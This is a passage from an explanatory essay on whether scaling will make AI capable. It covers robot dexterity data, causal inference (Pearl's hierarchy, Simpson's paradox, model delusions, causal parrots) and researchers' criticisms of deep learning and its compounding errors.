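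Goldberg told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that he suspects robots will need even more data than language models do. He reasoned that a sentence is a one-dimensional string drawn from perhaps 20,000 common words, whereas a hand has about 20 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), and the number of possible positions grows exponentially with the number of degrees of freedom.

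But the number of possible word sequences also grows exponentially. If each of 20 joints has ten possible positions, the hand has 10^20 poses, while 20,000 words can form about 10^86 strings of 20 words. A sequence of hand poses offers more possibilities still, but no training set could cover either space. Language models work because real sentences follow patterns, and hand movements do too. The strength of those patterns is what matters, and counting the possibilities doesn't measure it. Goldberg himself sees some hope in neural networks' ability to compress images dramatically.

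### Why simulation and internet video fall short

A simulator can produce years of robot experience in hours, and simulated practice has worked well for drones and for robots that walk or do backflips. Goldberg's objection applies only to handling objects. When a fingertip presses on a shoelace, both deform, and the friction between them depends on microscopic details of their surfaces. Engineers can't measure these details accurately, let alone model them. The simulation looks right but gets the forces slightly wrong, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

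Grasping is an exception because it depends mostly on geometry. Goldberg's group used 10,000 digital object models to generate 6 million example grasps, and the resulting system, Dex-Net, could pick up almost anything visitors put in its bin. His company, Ambi Robotics, then took the method into warehouses, where many items come in loose bags. If a suction cup lands on a fold, the fold opens as the bag rises and the cup loses its hold. The researchers hadn't tested bags much, and bags are hard to simulate, so the company had to collect data from real ones.

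But a simulation doesn't always have to be accurate. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's cube, varying the friction, sizes and other properties so widely that the real world was just one more variation. The hand still dropped the cube often, and a rigid cube is easier to simulate than a shoelace. This is good evidence that simulated touch can be useful, but not that it can make a robot reliable with soft objects.

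Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video. Much of it shows people cooking, folding laundry and doing other useful things with their hands. But it is hard to recover precise three-dimensional movements of fingers and objects from flat images. Better computer vision could solve that problem, but Brooks's objection would remain, because even a perfect record of how the fingers moved would omit how hard they pressed.

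### Testing the arithmetic

Goldberg told The Investor's Podcast that he was "sort of exaggerating to make a point" with the 100,000-year figure. It depends on three questionable assumptions: that robots need as much data as language models, that people will keep collecting it at the same rate, and that little of what a model learns from language and video helps a robot.

The amount needed depends on which language model one chooses. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens come to roughly a trillion words, which would take about 8,000 years to read. The amount depends even more on whether one counts time or data. A reader takes in about four words a second, while a robot can record several camera views and the position of every joint many times a second. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted in Scientific American, counted data and concluded that a four-year-old has seen 50 times as much as the biggest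 language models. By that measure, one year of seeing provides about twelve times as much data as a language model's training. This comparison is no fairer, since much of what a child sees is repetitive. But children, who have touch and the benefit of evolution, learn to button their clothes within a few years, so dexterity doesn't always require 100,000 years of experience.

Collection rates can also change. If the total doubled every year, one year of data would become 100,000 years' worth in about 17 years. A fleet of 100,000 robots running around the clock could record that much in a single year. According to *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, an essay by the roboticist Chris Paxton, a mobile four-armed kit for recording demonstrations costs a little over $30,000, about as much as a single research arm used to cost. At that price, 100,000 kits would cost about $3 billion, and operators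 at $25 an hour would add about $22 billion. The largest technology companies could afford this. The data would also need to be varied, since another thousand hours of folding the same towel adds little, and variety would be harder to buy.

Companies are looking for cheaper methods anyway. *Teleoperation Data Is The Wrong Unit Of Scale for Physical AI* reports that Nvidia has pretrained a robot model on 20,854 hours of first-person human video. Collecting such video may be the quickest way to close Goldberg's gap, but it yields mostly the kind of data that Brooks considers wrong.

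Transfer from internet data already helps robots recognise objects, and Goldberg agrees that a robot can now identify an orange jumper on a table when asked for it. Buttoning the jumper is the hard part, and text contains little information about how a button feels as it goes through the hole. Transfer therefore reduces the total robot data needed, but probably helps least with the contact skills in dispute.

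Without these assumptions, the gap could shrink from 100,000 years to a few decades or less. The gap is still a good explanation of why robots were behind language models in 2025, but it can't be used to predict when they will catch up.

### Robots that earn their own data

Goldberg's remedy is to build robots that are useful now and let them collect data while they work. Learning alone doesn't yet make them reliable enough for customers, so he combines it with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering. This means using separate modules, based on geometry and physics, for jobs such as planning an arm's path or filtering a noisy signal. Engineers can test and repair each module individually. The data from the working robots then improves them and helps them learn related skills. His examples are the driverless taxi company Waymo and Ambi. Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million packages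 in four years and produced 22 years of data, which the company has used to develop a robot that stacks boxes.

This is a sound way to pay for data, but it is slow by Goldberg's own arithmetic. At Ambi's average rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 18,000 years. Most of the recordings also show suction cups lifting parcels, which teaches a robot little about fastening buttons or tying shoelaces. The approach leads to general dexterity only if each skill makes the next much easier to learn, or if the number of working robots grows enormously.

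### The debate among roboticists

In May 2025 Goldberg moderated a debate at a robotics conference in Atlanta on whether data will solve robotics. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science Robotics*, presents the arguments, and MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes the speakers' positions.

Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake, both of MIT, argued for data. Rus said that physics-based models work in controlled settings but fail outside them, and that nobody can write down first principles for folding laundry. Tedrake described a two-armed robot with simple grippers that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations across several tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that programmers once had to specify. This is evidence against the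 strongest claim, that more data does not improve dexterity at all, but it doesn't show how far the improvement will go.

Aude Billard of EPFL in Switzerland stressed that real-world robot data is scarce and that physical tasks vary endlessly. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT warned that without models, engineers risk building systems that work "until they suddenly don't", which is unacceptable where safety is at stake. Frank Park of Seoul National University argued that principles of motion and force contain knowledge that data alone won't fully capture. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech favoured combining data with models. He cited robots trained on raw data that struggled with unusual cases a physics-based model could have predicted.

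Rus and Tedrake defended learning from data, but not from video alone. Rus's group records fingertip pressure and muscle movement as volunteers chop vegetables, and Tedrake said that robots need sensors for force and touch. Brooks could therefore be right about Figure and Tesla even if Rus and Tedrake are right that learning from data will produce dexterity.

Even Goldberg expects learned methods to eventually overtake engineered ones and produce general-purpose robots, though he told The Robot Report that robot surgeons and butlers would not arrive within ten years. Paxton, who used to favour explicit planning, now also thinks data will solve robotics, but he expects that robots will have to collect much of it themselves because human demonstrations will run out. Tedrake thinks the whole project may take decades.

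## The case that prediction alone does not yield causal knowledge

Better sensors could make a robot's recordings more complete, but some causality researchers think that even perfect recordings would not show what would happen if the robot did something else. In scaling-law terms, they predict an error floor, a level of error that further scaling would not reduce, for both language models and robots.

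### Pearl's three levels

The best-known version of this argument comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. His *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them.

- Association is about what seeing one thing tells us about another. Customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, and a shop can discover this from its sales records.
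- Intervention is about what happens if someone acts. The shop might want to know how much floss it would sell if it doubled the price of toothpaste.
- A counterfactual is about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Someone took an aspirin and their headache went away, but perhaps it would have gone away anyway.

A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about associations and interventions, but a model that can answer those cannot necessarily answer counterfactual ones. Pearl (2018) also described seven tasks that researchers had accomplished with causal models and that he considered beyond the reach of systems that learn only associations.

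In Pearl's notation, P(Y | X) is the probability of Y given that we observe X, and P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if we make X happen. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (Zhang, Ramezani and Naeim, 2021) gives the example of a barometer. Rain is more likely when the barometer reads low, so P(rain | low) is high. But pushing the needle down by hand doesn't affect the weather, so P(rain | do(low)) is the ordinary chance of rain.

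A correlation between two variables often misleads us about the effect of changing one of them, because a confounder, or common cause, makes them vary together. Countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per person, with a correlation of 0.79. A likely explanation is that rich countries tend to have both more chocolate and better universities. A causal graph of this explanation has an arrow from wealth to chocolate, another from wealth to prizes, and none between chocolate and prizes. To work out the effect of an intervention, we delete every arrow that points into the variable we are setting, because its usual causes no longer determine it. Here, deleting the arrow from wealth to chocolate leaves no path between chocolate and prizes, so the graph predicts no extra prizes if a government gives everyone free chocolate.

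### Kidney stones

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) illustrates the problem with a 1986 study of kidney-stone patients in London hospitals. Treatment A was open surgery, and treatment B was keyhole surgery, which removes the stone through a small incision.

| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients | Adjusted for stone size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) | 83% |
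| Treatment B | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) | 78% |

B did better overall, but A did better on both small and large stones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. In *Confounding*, a post on his website, the AI researcher Léon Bottou explains that doctors tried to avoid open surgery unless the stones were very large, so A got the difficult cases. About 75% of A's patients had large stones, compared with 23% of B's. Stone size is a confounder because it affected both the choice of treatment and the chance of success.

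A fair comparison gives both treatments the same mix of patients. If stone size is the only confounder, the adjustment formula does this:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is success and z is stone size. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) applies the formula to this study. The formula multiplies a treatment's success rate for each stone size by that size's share of all 700 patients, then adds the results. Small stones made up 51% of cases and large stones 49%.

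- For A, 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.833.
- For B, 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.779.

So if every patient had received A, about 83% of the treatments would have succeeded, compared with 78% if every patient had received B. Replacing P(z) with P(z | x) in the same sum gives the unadjusted rates, which are weighted by the mix of stones each treatment was actually used on.

Even a model trained on ten million such records would still learn the misleading success rates, 78% for A and 83% for B, if the records left out stone size. Those rates would predict outcomes well as long as doctors kept choosing treatments in the same way. But if a hospital relied on them and gave everyone B, it would expect 83% of treatments to succeed, but only 78% would.

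Recording stone size isn't enough either, because the numbers alone can't establish whether to adjust for it. The same table could have come from a trial that assigned two drugs by coin toss, with the columns dividing patients by their blood pressure after treatment. The drugs might work by lowering blood pressure, so adjusting for it could hide part of their effect. B's higher overall rate would be the right guide in that trial. The right choice differs between the two studies even though their numbers are identical, so making it requires knowledge of what causes what.

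There could also be confounders that nobody recorded. Bottou suggests, for example, that the availability of an experienced surgeon might have affected both the treatment and its outcome. Choosing treatments at random solves this problem because nothing about the case, including the surgeon's availability, influences who gets which treatment.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that the kidney-stone problem is typical. By their causal hierarchy theorem, data from a lower level almost never determine the answers to all questions at a higher one. Precisely, if we drew a causal model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that its lower-level data determined every higher-level answer would be zero.

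Observations alone never fully determine how a system will respond to interventions. For every system, another would produce exactly the same observations but respond differently to an intervention. More data and computing power can't help, because even complete observational data would fit both systems.

Experiments don't settle every counterfactual either. Suppose that in a randomised trial, half the patients who take a drug survive, and so do half of those who don't take it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save half of the patients and kill the other half. A patient who took the drug and died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have lived without it in the second. A larger trial couldn't distinguish these cases, because nobody can both take the drug and not take it.

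This theorem covers only what can be inferred from the data alone, so Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result.

Observations can support causal conclusions when combined with assumptions. In the kidney stone example, it was enough to assume that stone size affects both treatment and outcome and that nothing else affects both. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes such assumptions as restricting the set of possible causal models, which can eliminate those that would give a different answer. Some assumptions are quite general. For example, researchers can often recover parts of a causal graph from observations by assuming that no two effects cancel out exactly. But some assumption is always necessary, and *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) includes this requirement in its definition of the field.

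Recorded experiments can also supply the missing causal information. The internet contains the results of many randomised trials, and a system that learns from them is learning from interventions that other people carried out. A system can also act for itself, as in reinforcement learning, which Bareinboim and colleagues place at the level of intervention.

Data that don't settle a causal question may also still narrow the range of possible answers. Of the 700 kidney-stone patients, 350 received A, and it succeeded for 273 of them. The other 350 could all have failed or all have succeeded with A, so if everyone had received it, the success rate would have been between 39% and 89%, whatever the confounders were. That range is too wide to choose a treatment by, but it is still information about an intervention.

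The theorem therefore shows that passive observation alone is not enough for causal knowledge. It applies much less to systems trained on reports of other people's experiments and then on the results of their own actions, as leading language models are.

### When a model takes its own actions as evidence

In the DeepMind paper *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed that a model can predict an expert perfectly and still go wrong when it takes the expert's place. Ramani and Wang's concern in The Gradient about imitators that misread their own actions comes from this result.

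In one example, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A sequence model, which predicts the next item in a series as language models do, learns from recordings of the expert. The recordings include which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. In them, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

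Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks one at random and then predicts what is inside. In the recordings, the chosen box always held the prize, so the model assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, whichever box it picked, when the correct probability is ½. Ortega and colleagues call this kind of error a delusion. The location of the prize is a confounder that determined both the expert's choice and the contents of the box, but it did not influence the model's choice.

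Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions:

P(prize | a) = 1, but P(prize | do(a)) = ½

Here a is the act of opening a particular box. When the model updates its estimate of where the prize is, it uses what it finds inside the box but leaves out the probability that the expert would have chosen that box. It therefore doesn't treat its own choice as evidence of where the prize is.

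A second example involves five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the recordings plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss cuts the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third. But if the model treats its own choice as the expert's, the choice multiplies those odds by six, so the losing play doubles them overall.

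A model can get stuck this way. Ortega and colleagues ran three simulations of 20 plays each. The deluded model settled on the best machine in one run and spent most of the other two on a bad one. When it treated its actions as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

Language models have the same problem, because the text they continue includes their own earlier words. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that tells a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu. The customer replies that there are only tacos, and the chatbot agrees, but when the customer asks again, it says there are cheeseburgers. The chatbot made up its first answer, then treated it as evidence about the menu.

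To train a model that avoids delusions, Ortega and colleagues let it act while an expert who has the hidden information shows what they would have done at each point. The model learns to match the expert's choices, but its own choices determine how the situation develops. This method requires an expert to be present. If the model has only recordings and opens a different box from the expert, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Even having every possible recording wouldn't help, because the same confounder affected all of them. Ortega and colleagues described this in 2021 as an open problem.

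Robots that copy teleoperated demonstrations can have the same problem. Suppose an operator remembers which drawer the scissors are in, but the robot's cameras never recorded anyone putting them there. The robot could learn to open a drawer at random and then behave as if the scissors must be inside.

But delusions are a fault in one way of using a predictor, and they don't show that a predictor can't learn about causes. They matter little when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. Standard reinforcement learning doesn't treat the learner's actions as evidence. Language models now get a lot of reinforcement learning, so if a delusion lowers a model's reward, further training can reduce the delusion. The result is good evidence that a model needs some experience of its own actions, which is weaker than Ramani and Wang's conclusion that learning a causal model is still a major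 hurdle.

### Planning, science and unfamiliar situations

People who think AI needs causal models usually point to three things that depend on them. One is planning, because a planner has to compare actions it hasn't taken. Records of past behaviour can be a poor guide to what those actions would do, as they would be for a hospital that chose a treatment from the unadjusted kidney-stone figures.

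Science also depends on causal knowledge. Bareinboim and colleagues describe how scientists combine observations with experiments to work out hidden mechanisms, which then let them predict things outside their data. For example, biologists can predict how a virus might disrupt a normal protein pathway, and economists can predict how higher interest rates would affect spending. This is probably the most important point for transformative AI, because if faster long-run growth comes from new ideas, an AI that couldn't discover causes would leave a central part of research to people.

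Causal models also help in unfamiliar situations, because a correlation may hold only under the conditions that produced it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to recognise physical activities from very active people and may do badly with bedridden elderly patients. Causal relations tend to be more stable. How well surgery works on a large stone shouldn't depend on how the hospital decides who gets surgery, so knowing that relation remains useful when the hospital changes its rules. Researchers have since proved versions of this claim for agents that cope well with enough such changes.

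These are good reasons to think that a very capable system must be able to work out the effects of actions, but they don't show that engineers have to build causal graphs into it. A large network might learn to do equivalent calculations if its training included enough interventions. Also, many valuable jobs, such as transcription, need little more than prediction under steady conditions.

### Causal parrots

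Language models often answer causal questions correctly, which seems hard to reconcile with the view that prediction doesn't yield causal knowledge. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) suggest that the models merely repeat causal facts from the text they were trained on, as a parrot would. For example, a person could learn that higher altitudes cause lower temperatures by taking measurements in many places and analysing them with suitable assumptions, or by reading it on Wikipedia. Language models learn it by reading.

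Zečević and colleagues describe a loophole in the causal hierarchy theorem, since the causal knowledge that observations lack may itself be written down in the training data. They formalise this with a "meta" causal model, whose variables can be facts about another causal model. In the chocolate example, one variable could be the causal graph itself. Anyone who sees that graph can tell, without doing an experiment, that chocolate doesn't cause Nobel prizes. They conjecture that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it is only because the fact was in its training data and repeating it minimised its training error.

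This also explains why the theorem doesn't rule out good answers to everyday causal questions. In text-based tasks, "intervention" means an action introduced into a described situation, not a change to the process that generates the data (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026, *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*).

The abstract of *Causal Parrots* states that language models "cannot be causal", but the argument for this is a conjecture. To prove it, Zečević and colleagues would have to identify what generated the causal facts in the training data and show that repeating those facts was the best way to reduce training error. They consider both steps infeasible or extremely difficult. Their tests, mostly on early models such as GPT-3, measure only whether models answer correctly.

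The contrast between repeating and understanding is also less sharp than the term "causal parrot" suggests. Zečević and colleagues acknowledge that people, too, usually just recall that it is colder at higher altitudes. By their definition, a model is causal with respect to a question if it gives the right answer about the intervention, wherever it learned that answer. A model that only repeats correct answers would therefore count as causal on those questions.

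How much the conjecture rules out depends on what counts as a fact. Textbooks explain confounders and the adjustment formula, and a model that learned these rules could apply them to data on a disease nobody has written about. This would be real causal inference, even though the model learned the method by reading, as students do. If general rules like these count as facts, the conjecture rules out very little.

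The thesis is most convincing when applied to a model that can only repeat claims from its training data. Such a model would pass on common mistakes and have no basis for answering questions that nobody has investigated, which matter most in research. To answer those, an AI would have to analyse new data under assumptions it could defend, or run experiments.

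## The case that current deep-learning methods are near their limits

Some critics think that deep learning as a whole is near its limits. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, is the basis of nearly all recent AI. These critics often combine two separate claims. The first is that developers will run out of the computing power, money, electricity or text that scaling requires. The second is that the method lacks something that no amount of these resources would supply. Cheaper chips or a new source of data would answer the first claim but not the second.

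### Running out of inputs

A power law makes each gain more expensive than the last. Training a language model takes computing power roughly in proportion to N × D, the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. If a developer divides extra computing power between the two in the best way, the size and data penalties in the Chinchilla formula shrink together, in proportion to C^−k, where C is computing power and

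k = ab/(a + b) = (0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.15

Ten times the computing power therefore removes about 30% of the avoidable loss (the part above E). Halving the avoidable loss takes about 91 times the computing power. Halving it again takes another 91-fold increase and lowers the loss by only half as much.

Suppose a training run costs $100 million and draws 30 megawatts. At constant prices and efficiency, a run of the same duration that halved the avoidable loss would cost about $9 billion and draw 2.7 gigawatts. Halving it again would take $830 billion and 250 gigawatts, roughly half the average electricity consumption of the United States. With the data exponent from the 2024 refit, the second halving would cost closer to $250 billion. Better chips and training methods reduce these costs, and a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in useful ability, so we can't determine from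 the formula when scaling stops being worthwhile.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks current deep-learning methods are close to their limits. In Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, he described the gains since GPT-4 as "incremental and expensive" and suggested that companies had invested too much to admit a mistake. But under a power law, gains are incremental and expensive at every scale, including scales at which developers were happy to keep paying.

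Text is a different kind of limit because developers can't easily buy more of it. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, forecast that training sets would match the whole stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. This could happen slightly earlier if developers "overtrain" their models, using more text than is optimal for a model's size, usually to get a small model that is cheap to run. Once the text runs out, a bigger model helps only up to a point. With Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, for example, the formula gives a loss of at least 1.85 however large the model is. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that developers could still make progress by generating synthetic data, transferring learning from fields with more data, or finding methods that need less.

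Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls synthetic data "a big mistake". In the 2026 Sequoia Capital interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, his co-founder Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. To synthesize its training data, experts would first have to work out what good echo data look like, so human knowledge would still be the bottleneck. Like Goldberg, Sutton thinks simulations get important physical details wrong, such as the wear in a robot's motors.

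The interviewer objected that newer self-driving car companies had trained their systems mainly in simulation. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to keep correcting those simulators. That would make the approach expensive, but it doesn't show that the approach fails. Sutton and Javed's case is also weaker for mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check answers, so a model can learn from its own attempts without a person marking them.

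### Predicting words and predicting the world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks language models predict the wrong thing. He left Meta in late 2025 and started AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion to develop an alternative, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token, but nobody could list every possible next second of a video. LeCun gives the example of a dropped bottle in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. We know it will fall and perhaps splash, but we can't predict every droplet. A system that tried to predict every pixel would devote much of its effort to unpredictable details.

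LeCun therefore wants systems to learn abstract "world models" that leave such details out. In a lecture, he defined a world model as one that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action (Brown University, 2026). A robot with a good world model could compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. In Pearl's terms, it could predict the effects of interventions.

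LeCun cites the lack of domestic robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere as evidence that current methods fall short. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes him as saying that language models are "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video. This is too strong, because many vision-language-action models are built on language models and do control robots, though clumsily. Goldberg's data gap could also explain the lack of domestic robots, even if the method is sound. In June 2026 LeCun was more moderate, telling an audience in Paris that better language models could be one way forward, but "kind of a slow way".

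Sutton also complains that language models predict words, but he is more concerned that they lack a goal. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview with Patel, he argues that pretraining teaches a model to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. When the model then responds to a user, it gets no feedback on whether the response was right, as a reinforcement learner would.

The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that developers now train language models with reinforcement learning too, and that one had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because its rules are known, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of physical actions. He is right that success in mathematics doesn't guarantee success at physical tasks. But his answer doesn't refute Patel's main point that developers can give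 a language model a goal after pretraining it.

### Learning after release

Sutton has a better case when he criticises language models for not learning after release. Developers usually fix a model's weights before releasing it, so nothing it encounters in use changes them. He and Javed think this can't work in the long run. Their "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is far more complex than any mind, so a mind can only approximate it and has to keep adjusting to the part it is in.

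Javed gives the example of people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk by watching their feet. He acknowledges that some AI products already keep learning, including a code-completion model from the company Cursor. But Cursor updates the model with data from many users at once, so one person can't teach their own copy something specific.

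Updating a model after every new example tends to erase what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton considers this "totally curable". He proposes giving each weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change, and continually adding new units with random weights, so that the network can keep learning. He and Javed have not yet shown that this works in a very large model.

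Language models can also adapt without changing their weights, by using their context (the text they are currently processing). Patel pointed out that a model working on a mathematics problem will sometimes reject its approach as wrong and start again. Context is probably enough for many short jobs, but it is a less convincing substitute for the months of practice a person needs to learn a trade.

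### Learning too little from each example

Ilya Sutskever's doubts carry particular weight because he was chief scientist of OpenAI while it demonstrated the benefits of scale. He now runs a rival company, Safe Superintelligence. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that research ideas now matter most again. He expected a hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform everything.

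Sutskever's main reason is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other does well after 100 hours. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks models resemble the first. He also suspects that companies choose reinforcement learning tasks similar to well-known tests, which would help explain why models had less economic impact than people would expect from their high test scores.

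Sutskever infers that people have a better general method of learning than current models do. People learn mathematics and programming from far fewer examples than models need, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He accepts that an evolutionary head start might explain why people learn quickly in vision and in movement, such as dexterity.

This is good evidence that a better method exists, but it doesn't show that AI needs one. An inefficient learner can still become very skilled if it has enough data. Inefficiency matters most where data are scarce, as they are for robots, and is also partly why developers might run out of text. According to The Decoder (2025), Sutskever later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing.

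In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into skill at unfamiliar tasks. He argued that skill itself is a poor measure of intelligence because a developer can increase it with more training data or by building in knowledge of the task. His ARC puzzles test this efficiency by showing a few coloured grids before and after an unknown change. The solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid.

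In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model solved 76% of a hidden set of these puzzles within the contest's spending limit, and 88% with about 170 times as much computing power. So current methods were not stuck on this kind of task, although a measure of efficiency should count the extra computing power against the model.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist, is more concerned about reliability. In a 2022 Scientific American essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, he argued that the newest systems still had the same old problems. In a simple example from his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), a small network learned to copy binary numbers, but its training examples were all even numbers, which end in 0. Given 1111, it produced 1110. A person would probably have guessed the rule "copy the input", but the part of the network responsible for the last digit had only learned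 to produce 0.

Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules that apply to any input. A modern language model can write a one-line program that copies any number, so earlier networks' failure at this task is weak evidence about what today's systems can do. Marcus could fairly reply that the program is a symbolic method.

### Where the critics disagree

These critics disagree about what is missing. Marcus wants explicit rules, but Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues, partly from the decline of symbolic AI, that methods that scale with computation eventually beat those that rely on human knowledge. Sutton considers language models both a success for scaling and a case of relying too much on human knowledge, and estimates that fluent language is at most a quarter of intelligence.

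LeCun mainly wants to change what a model predicts, while Sutton mainly wants it to keep learning from its own actions. Both differ from Sutskever on how much current methods can still achieve. Sutskever said that robots could become dexterous with a huge amount of simulated training, though he doubted they could learn new skills in the real world as quickly as people do. Sutton thinks an agent should learn its own simulator from experience.

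Any of these five prominent critics could still be right, but because they disagree about what is missing, their views don't amount to five independent endorsements of the same idea. Most of them also criticise language models more than deep learning itself. LeCun's world models are neural networks, and Sutton's remedy for forgetting modifies the standard training algorithm. When Patel suggested that one technique might be hard to get working, Sutskever accused him of lacking faith in deep learning.

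### Errors that compound

Russell blames unreliable generalisation on the structure of the networks. A feedforward circuit passes information through a fixed number of layers, without loops. A short program with a loop can add numbers of any length, but a feedforward circuit may need separate parts for each length, so it can become what he calls "a glorified lookup table". As evidence, he cites ordinary players who have beaten "superhuman" Go programs. Language models can partly avoid this limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, which lets them repeat an operation as often as necessary, though each extra step adds another chance of error.

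*Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) tested language models on problems that combine many simple steps, including long multiplication and logic puzzles. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right, but almost none with four or five digits. The researchers represented each problem as a graph of intermediate results, and models did better when similar pieces of the graph had appeared in their training data. After training on many multiplications, GPT-3 was nearly perfect at sizes it had practised but still failed at larger ones. This suggests that the models were matching familiar fragments and had not learned a general procedure.

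*Faith and Fate* also gives a mathematical reason to expect failure on long problems. If each step has an independent probability e of going wrong, and any mistake ruins the answer, the probability of completing n steps correctly is

P = (1 − e)^n

A model that is 99% reliable at each step has a 0.99^100 ≈ 37% chance of completing 100 steps. At 99.9% per step, its chance is about 90%. If e is the error rate per step, the model can complete roughly 0.69/e steps half the time, which is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%. To complete tasks ten times as long with the same success rate, the model therefore needs to make a tenth as many errors per step.

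The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but in practice they may cluster. In an extreme case, a model could get every step right on 99% of tasks and every step wrong on the rest. It would still be 99% reliable per step and would complete 99% of tasks, however long they were.

The assumption that every mistake is fatal matters more. Suppose that after going wrong, the model has a probability r of getting back on track at each later step. Over a long task, the probability that it is on track settles at

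P = r/(r + e)

With e at 1% and r at 10%, the model's long-run chance of being on track is 91%, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. The proof by Dziri and colleagues allows for recovery only when a later mistake happens to cancel an earlier one, but a model that checks its work can also correct mistakes deliberately. Even if r is only 1%, its long-run chance of being on track is 50%, whereas the simple formula predicts almost certain failure.

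How often models recover from their mistakes depends on the task. Patel's example of a model restarting a proof suggests that they sometimes do, and an Olympiad medal would be hard to win otherwise. But Sutskever described a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. Checking works best when there is an outside test, such as running a program. It works less well when the model checks its answer using the same misunderstanding that produced it, and it can't undo a physical mistake, such as a robot dropping a glass.

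### What AI researchers thought in 2025

Many researchers share the critics' doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed researchers about whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield artificial general intelligence. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% considered this "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The question's wording covers all current approaches, although Live Science described it as being about language models.

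The survey had 475 respondents (AAAI, 2025). About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, 53% were in North America, and about a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, so the 76% may not describe the whole sample. For example, slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning, which is much closer to Marcus's view than to Sutton's.

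The result is good evidence that many academic researchers had doubts about scaling when the society published it in March 2025. It is weaker evidence about what AI can do, because many of the people building the largest models work in companies, and experts have often misjudged the pace of progress. The question was also about general intelligence, which transformative AI may not require.

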